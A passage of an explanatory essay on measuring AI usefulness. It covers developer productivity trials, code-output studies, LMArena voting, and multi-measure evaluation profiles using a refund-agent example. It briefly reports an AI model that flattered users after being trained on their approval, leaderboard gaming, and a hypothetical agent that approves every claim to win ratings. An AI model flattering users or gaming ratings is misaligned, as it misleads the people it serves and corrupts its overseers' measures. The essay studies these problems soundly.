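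METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. METR (2026) reports that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the returning developers and 4% less for the new ones. Both confidence intervals include zero. METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks the true gain is probably larger, because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they did not want to do unaided. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without.

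Suppose a developer has ten tasks, and AI would cut five of them from 20 hours to two but make no difference to the other five. If the developer submits only the tasks that AI doesn't speed up, even a perfectly randomised trial will find that AI saves no time. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made more people drop out. Some developers now ran several agents at once, so nobody could say exactly how long each task had taken.

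### From more code to more useful software

Studies that use company records don't have to persuade people to work without AI, but they don't assign the tools at random. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had called for twice as many code changes per engineer. Between early 2025 and April 2026, the average number of changes per developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month.

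To estimate how much of this was due to AI, the researchers compared the change in each developer's output after adopting AI with the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same over those months. By this method, AI had raised output to about 1.5 times its earlier level. The rest of the increase reached everyone at about the same time, and the researchers cannot tell from the data whether AI caused it. The estimate also depends on the method, since developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it.

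The median change grew from 35 to 61 lines, which suggests that developers weren't meeting the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The share of changes that reversed earlier ones did not rise, which is also a good sign, but reversals are a crude measure of quality. They miss problems that develop slowly, such as code that is hard to maintain.

Human review declined, however, as each reviewer had to handle about twice as many changes. People reviewed 68% of changes, down from 89%, and left written comments on 21%, down from 39%, while automated review spread to 84%. The company's target covered none of this, and He and colleagues did not measure whether customers got better software.

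Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, came closer to measuring that. They used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They matched people who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. The table gives the estimated effect of adopting all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unsupervised:

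| What they counted | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits therefore rose by 180%, but releases by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to people, who still have to review the code and prepare each release. In their model, the output $Y$ of each stage depends on the work $A$ that arrives from the previous stage and the human effort $H$ available to deal with it. They estimate that the two are poor substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. If both have equal weight, chosen here for simplicity, this gives

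$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}A^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

If $A$ and $H$ both start at 1, $Y$ also starts at 1. Tripling the incoming code while human effort stays the same raises output by only 24%, and even unlimited code could raise it by no more than 26%.

The last step is to measure whether people use the software. More new apps appeared in several of the four online marketplaces the study covered, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of them. The new apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them. The study also leaves out most software that companies build for their own use, where AI might help more. Still, a coding agent's success rate on separate tasks poorly predicts how much more software people will use.

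### What votes measure

Asking users which system they prefer is cheaper than measuring their results. Visitors to LMArena vote between two unnamed models' answers to a question of their own. The site turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players. If models A and B have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the chance that a voter prefers A is about

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

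A system with a 70-point lead over another wins about 60% of the votes between them. This is still a success rate, where success means being chosen by the voter. Its advantages are that the questions come from real people, keep changing and need no answer key. For matters of taste, such as which of two birthday poems is nicer, there may be no better criterion.

Voters are less reliable on questions they cannot answer themselves. They may reward a long, confident, neatly formatted reply without noticing that it is wrong. Companies can also tailor a model to the voters. In April 2025, an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, adjusted for conversation, ranked second on LMArena, but the publicly downloadable version later ranked 32nd.

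Meta had also tested 27 versions privately before the launch, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Shivalika Singh and colleagues. Testing many versions and publishing only the best score raises the published rating even if the versions are equally good. With a typical error of ten points in each rating, the luckiest of 27 equally good versions would be rated about 20 points too high.

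### Flattery, approval and benefit

Votes can also make a model worse if its developer trains on them. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users and agree with them excessively, and began withdrawing it within days. The company had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it believed had weakened the other training signals that limited flattery. Automatic tests had looked good, and users in a small trial had seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers had felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

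The refund shop would have the same problem if it judged its agent by customers' ratings. An agent that approved every claim would probably get the best ratings, including from fraudsters.

Even honest users can approve of something that does them no good. In experiments that Myra Cheng and colleagues reported in 2025, people discussed personal conflicts with either a flattering model or a more critical one. Those who used the flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends, yet they rated its answers higher and were more inclined to use it again. METR's first group of developers also wrongly believed that AI had saved them time.

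Patients may not be able to tell good medical answers from mediocre ones either. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) asked ten laypeople and five doctors to rate answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The laypeople rated all three favourably and similarly. They found ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when doctors rated them more accurate and complete, though they tended to trust Gemini more when doctors rated it more accurate. With so few raters, these patterns are only suggestive. Ease of understanding also matters, because an accurate answer is unlikely to help a patient who cannot follow it.

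Open questions can reveal concerns that a choice between two answers would miss. In a 2026 study by Huang and colleagues at Anthropic, an AI interviewer asked more than 80,000 users of the company's Claude models about their hopes and fears for AI. Unreliability was the most common concern, raised by about a quarter of them, ahead of the effects on jobs and the loss of human autonomy. The respondents were volunteers who already used Claude, so the study leaves out people who had given up on AI or never tried it. The interviews also cannot show how often the models were wrong, because users do not notice every mistake.

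## Profiles in place of a single score

A shop that tests its refund agent on past requests, on repeated attempts and with real customers gets several figures. The manager can keep them side by side as a profile or combine them into one score. A single score makes agents easier to rank, but it can hide a weakness that matters to the shop. How much it hides depends largely on whether agents that do well on one test also do well on the others.

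### Seven measures and the bill

The best-known early profile is HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), which Percy Liang, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford published in 2022. They tested 30 models on 16 core tasks and measured up to seven things on each: accuracy, calibration, robustness to small changes in the text, fairness between groups of people, bias, toxic language and efficiency. More accurate models were mostly also more robust and fairer, but there were some large exceptions. On a test of questions about stories, the model with the third-highest accuracy fell from 72.6% to 38.9% after changes to the text such as typing errors.

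HELM's measures still leave out most of what a system costs. Martínez-Plumed, Avin and colleagues (2018), in *Accounting for the Neglected Dimensions of AI Progress*, list eight resources that AI systems use up: data, expert knowledge, software, hardware, human help, computing, network capacity and time. In the simplest case, a system's value to one user is

$$U = B(\psi) - \sum_x C_x(r_x)$$

where $B(\psi)$ is the benefit from performance $\psi$, and $C_x(r_x)$ is the cost of using an amount $r_x$ of resource $x$.

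Suppose each correct refund saves the shop $3, each check by staff costs $1, and each uncaught mistake costs $2. An agent that is right 95% of the time but needs every payment checked is worth $1.85 a request. An agent that is right only 85% of the time but needs just a random tenth of its payments checked is worth more, at $2.18 a request (2.55 − 0.10 − 0.27).

Some costs arise once and others with every new user. If one agent costs $50,000 to build and $10 to set up in each shop, and another costs $5,000 to build and $100 to set up, the first is cheaper overall once more than 500 shops use it. A system can also burden people who had no say in buying it. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues give the example of automated telephone lines, which save companies money on staff but use up callers' time and patience.

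People who disagree about how much each measure matters can still rule out some systems. If one system is at least as good as another on every measure and better on at least one, nobody has a reason to choose the other. The systems that remain form the Pareto front. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues plotted error against power consumption for results from 22 papers on recognising handwritten digits, and most of the results were not on the front.

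In *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, Thomas and Uminsky (2020) recommend using several metrics without combining them into one score. They also recommend collecting first-hand accounts from users and involving the people the system affects, because any metric is only a proxy for what people care about. In one of their examples, researchers looked for signs in medical records that predicted a stroke, and a harmless breast lump was one of the best predictors. The records showed only strokes that a doctor had diagnosed, so the model had largely learned to identify people who often see doctors.

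### Rating what each question demands

A profile made of test scores still depends on the questions. A model with 60% in logic and 80% in mathematics may simply have faced harder logic questions. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, address this by rating the questions as well as the models. Their method has five steps:

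1. Choose the scales. There are 18, of which 11 cover general abilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover areas of knowledge. The last two cover how unusual a question is and how long it would take a person.
2. Write a rubric for each scale, from 0 (the question does not need this ability) to 5+, with example questions at every level.
3. Have a language model, GPT-4o, apply the rubrics. It rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks.
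4. Give the questions to the model under test and work out its success rate at each level of each scale. To limit interference from other difficulties, the results for level 3 in logic include only questions that rate no higher than 3 on every other scale.
5. Fit a falling S-shaped curve to the results. The model's ability is the level at which it has a 50% chance of success.

For example, suppose that in a story, Sally leaves a marble in a basket and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. The question "Where will Sally look for the marble?" might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

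If $\theta$ is the model's ability and $s$ is the steepness of the curve, the chance of success at level $l$ is

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{\,s(l-\theta)}}$$

A model with an ability of 4.3 and a steepness of 1 would succeed on 79% of questions at level 3 and 33% at level 5. Llama 3.1 405B has an ability of 4.3 in natural-science knowledge and answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly. In an earlier version of the paper, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) point out that adding hundreds of copies of the hardest questions would lower its success rate to below 40% but leave its ability at 4.3.

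GPT-4o seems to rate questions much as people do. Five people rated a sample of questions, and their agreement with one another averaged 0.83 on an index where researchers usually accept 0.7. The agreement between their joint ratings and GPT-4o's averaged 0.86.

The profiles help explain why some studies find that language models can reason and others that they cannot. A small DeepSeek model with abilities between 4.2 and 4.5 in three kinds of reasoning scored 90.5% on GSM8K, the school mathematics test, but 13.3% on OlymMATH Hard, a set of competition problems. Both are supposed to measure mathematical reasoning, but a typical GSM8K question needs levels 2, 1 and 0 of those three abilities, while a typical OlymMATH Hard question needs about 4 and sometimes 5.

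Zhou and colleagues also used the ratings to check the 20 benchmarks. They expected a good test to cover a wide range of levels of the ability it is meant to measure and to require little of anything else. None of the 20 did both. MedCalcBench, for instance, is meant to test medical calculation but mostly tests whether a model can find the relevant facts in a long patient record.

### How well the ratings predict success

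For each of 15 language models, Zhou and colleagues trained a small program to forecast which questions the model would get right. The program's only inputs were the 18 ratings and a figure for how easy the answer was to guess. They compared its forecasts with those of a Llama model they had trained to read the full question.

The table shows the forecasts' discrimination, which is how well they separate successes from failures. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The calibration error is in brackets, where 0 means perfect calibration.

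| Source of the questions | Forecasts from ratings | Forecasts from the full text |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 0.84 (0.01) | 0.84 (0.04) |
| New tasks | 0.81 (0.02) | 0.79 (0.08) |
| New benchmarks | 0.75 (0.04) | 0.69 (0.12) |

A success rate alone gives every question the same forecast, so its discrimination is 0.5. The ratings therefore add a lot for anyone who has to decide which requests to pass to staff. Once GPT-4o had rated the questions, the small program also took only four seconds to train for each model, compared with 300 hours for the program that read the full text.

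The forecasts get worse as the questions become less familiar, especially for models trained to reason at length. For OpenAI's o1, the forecasts' discrimination fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the research for general readers, reports about 88% accuracy on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o. This is probably a mistake, since discrimination for GPT-4o was 0.88 on familiar tasks and 0.85 on new ones.

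Good forecasts are evidence for the ratings, but they do not directly test the 18 ability levels. The forecasting program learned from each model's past results and never used the model's profile. The highest ability estimates are also partly guesswork, because the scales have no separate levels above 5 and the fitted curves depend heavily on the assumption that every model would fail at level 20. None of the 15 models is newer than early 2025. Many abilities of today's models would probably lie beyond the top of the scale, so the method needs harder questions before it can describe them.

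### Whether the scores move together

If all the scores rose and fell together, a profile would only repeat the same information. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 of capability and 39 of safety. They excluded eight that barely separated the models or were too sensitive to answer format, then compared how the other 48 ranked the models.

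The label on a capability benchmark made little difference to how it ranked the models. Reasoning benchmarks agreed with knowledge benchmarks about as well as they agreed with one another, and only summarisation benchmarks differed from the rest. Safety benchmarks agreed far less. Two benchmarks of bias, or two of refusing harmful requests, often ranked the models in unrelated orders. Because "bias" may cover several different things, Desai and colleagues do not take this as proof that the benchmarks are bad.

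Two safety measures give the clearest case for separate scores. Models that were better at refusing harmful requests tended to be worse at answering harmless ones that only sounded dangerous. A model that refused everything would score 100% on the first measure and 0% on the second, and a model that refused nothing would score the reverse. Both would average 50%, even though customers would find them very different.

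Some scores tracked a different trait from the one they were labelled as measuring. BBQ, a common test of bias, asks questions such as who is strong, given only that Maria and John often go to the gym together. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model may answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly, and accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other tests of bias. A developer who reports BBQ accuracy beside a reasoning score may therefore be reporting much the same thing twice.

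Benchmarks that use a language model as the judge also agreed with one another more than their subject matter would explain. Scores can move together because they share a judge, so a profile of ten such scores may contain less independent evidence than it appears to.

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, asked whether economic benchmarks, which imitate paid work, measure anything that academic ones miss. Zhu collected scores from July 2026 for 96 model configurations (each a model at one reasoning setting) on 12 benchmarks, four of them economic, then used factor analysis to look for the hidden capabilities, or factors, behind the scores. A single factor was enough by the rule Zhu had fixed in advance, and the economic benchmarks did not form a group of their own. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, the first still accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the benchmarks shared.

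Zhu then predicted each economic score from the other 11 benchmarks. Their simple average explained 77% of the variation, and three factors explained 81%. The three factors beat the average only with linear prediction methods, which worked best overall, and did worse than the average with methods based on decision trees. The other 11 also included the remaining economic benchmarks, so the test cannot show whether economic benchmarks as a group add anything. Zhu still recommends publishing the scores separately, because a single index does not capture the whole pattern.

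A single score therefore loses little when ranking models of very different strength, but it is less reliable when they are close. In Zhu's data, the average was typically off by about half a standard deviation in predicting an economic score. If such errors are independent and follow a bell curve, a model with a predicted lead of two standard deviations on paid work will almost certainly be ahead, but one with a predicted lead of 0.3 will be behind about a third of the time. Accuracy on the line has the same limitation when two models are nearly tied.

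Much of the agreement may also come from comparing old models with new ones, which are better at nearly everything. The main factor in Zhu's data followed release dates closely. A buyer usually chooses among models released within a few months of one another, so this trend is less useful for telling them apart.

A model can rank first and still be unfit for the job, as in Epoch AI's test on its own work, and even a perfect ranking would not show this.

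### How weights can change the winner

Suppose the shop has tested two agents, C and D, on 100 requests each. Success means paying the right amount, and consistency means doing so in all five attempts at a request. The user outcome is the share of customers who got the right refund and did not have to write again.

| | Agent C | Agent D |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 94% | 85% |
| Consistency | 74% | 80% |
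| User outcome | 66% | 78% |
| Score with weights of 70%, 15% and 15% | 86.8 | 83.2 |
| Score with equal weights | 78.0 | 81.0 |

Agent C wins if success counts for most of the score, and agent D wins if all three measures count equally. If the manager gives success a weight $w$ and splits the rest equally between the other two measures, the agents tie at $w = 0.5$. The test results don't show whether $w$ should be above or below 0.5. An agent's supplier could pick the weights after seeing the results and truthfully advertise the highest score.

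Weighting the measures also assumes that they are on comparable scales, as *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2018) notes. The three percentages in the table can at least be added, but if the manager included response time, the result would depend on whether the table gave it in seconds or minutes.

A weighted average also lets strength on one measure make up for weakness on another. Jo and Wilson (2026) argue in *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* that any way of combining results rests on a theory of capability, even when testers never state it. In one theory from educational testing, a pupil needs both addition and subtraction to work out 3 + 4 − 1, so being very good at addition does not make up for being unable to subtract.

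The manager can apply the same idea by setting a minimum for each measure before the test, say 80% for success and 75% for each of the others. Agent C fails on consistency and user outcome, while agent D passes all three, so the choice no longer depends on the weights. Rabanser and colleagues treat safety in a similar way.

Each minimum also needs a reason. The manager might set the minimum for user outcome at 75% because staff can answer follow-up messages from at most a quarter of customers. If both agents had met the minimums, the manager could have chosen the cheaper one, and if neither had, the shop could have kept its staff on the job.

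A minimum also turns a small difference into a pass or a fail. Agent C's consistency of 74% is just below the minimum, and with only 100 requests, chance could easily explain the shortfall. Its user outcome is a firmer reason to reject it, since the top of the 95% interval is 74.5%, still below the 75% minimum. Agent D passes with a user outcome of 78%, but the true figure could be as low as 69%. If it kept scoring 78%, the manager would need results from about 800 customers before the whole interval was above 75%.

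### What extra measures cost

Each added measure needs its own evidence. Desai and colleagues used about 1,050 hours of computing on Nvidia's H200 processors, even though they asked at most 1,000 questions from each benchmark. Measuring what happens to 800 customers also takes staff time. The costs of different systems are hard to compare too, because developers count them differently. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) found only two sets of public guidelines for counting them, one from an industry group.

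More minimums also mean more chances to fail by bad luck. If an agent has a 95% chance of passing each of ten independent tests, it has about a 60% chance of passing them all. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo use four indicators as a compromise between one number that gives little insight and a long list of overlapping indicators.

Thomas and Uminsky expect a set of metrics to be harder to game than a single one. They cite the law firm Clifford Chance, which stopped basing bonuses on billable hours alone and used seven criteria, including the quality of work and service to clients. The argument is strongest when improving one measure tends to worsen another. A developer can raise a refusal score by making a model refuse more often, but the score for answering harmless requests will fall. If ten measures all rely on the same language model as judge, a system that has learned to produce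 answers that judge rates highly could do well on all ten.

Minimums lead to their own kind of gaming. Thomas and Uminsky describe English hospitals in the 2000s, which had to see emergency patients within four hours. Some cancelled planned operations to move staff to the emergency department, and some kept patients waiting in ambulances outside. Official figures showed that 90% of patients were seen in time, but only 69% of surveyed patients said they had been. Goodhart's law applies to every target on the list, so someone also has to monitor what the list leaves out.

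People still disagree about the weights because they want different things. The shop's owner may care most about the cost of each request, and customers about not having to write twice. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues doubt that any single formula can serve both. If a tester publishes the separate figures, each group can apply its own weights and minimums, and anyone can check whether a supplier's preferred weights determined which system ranked first.
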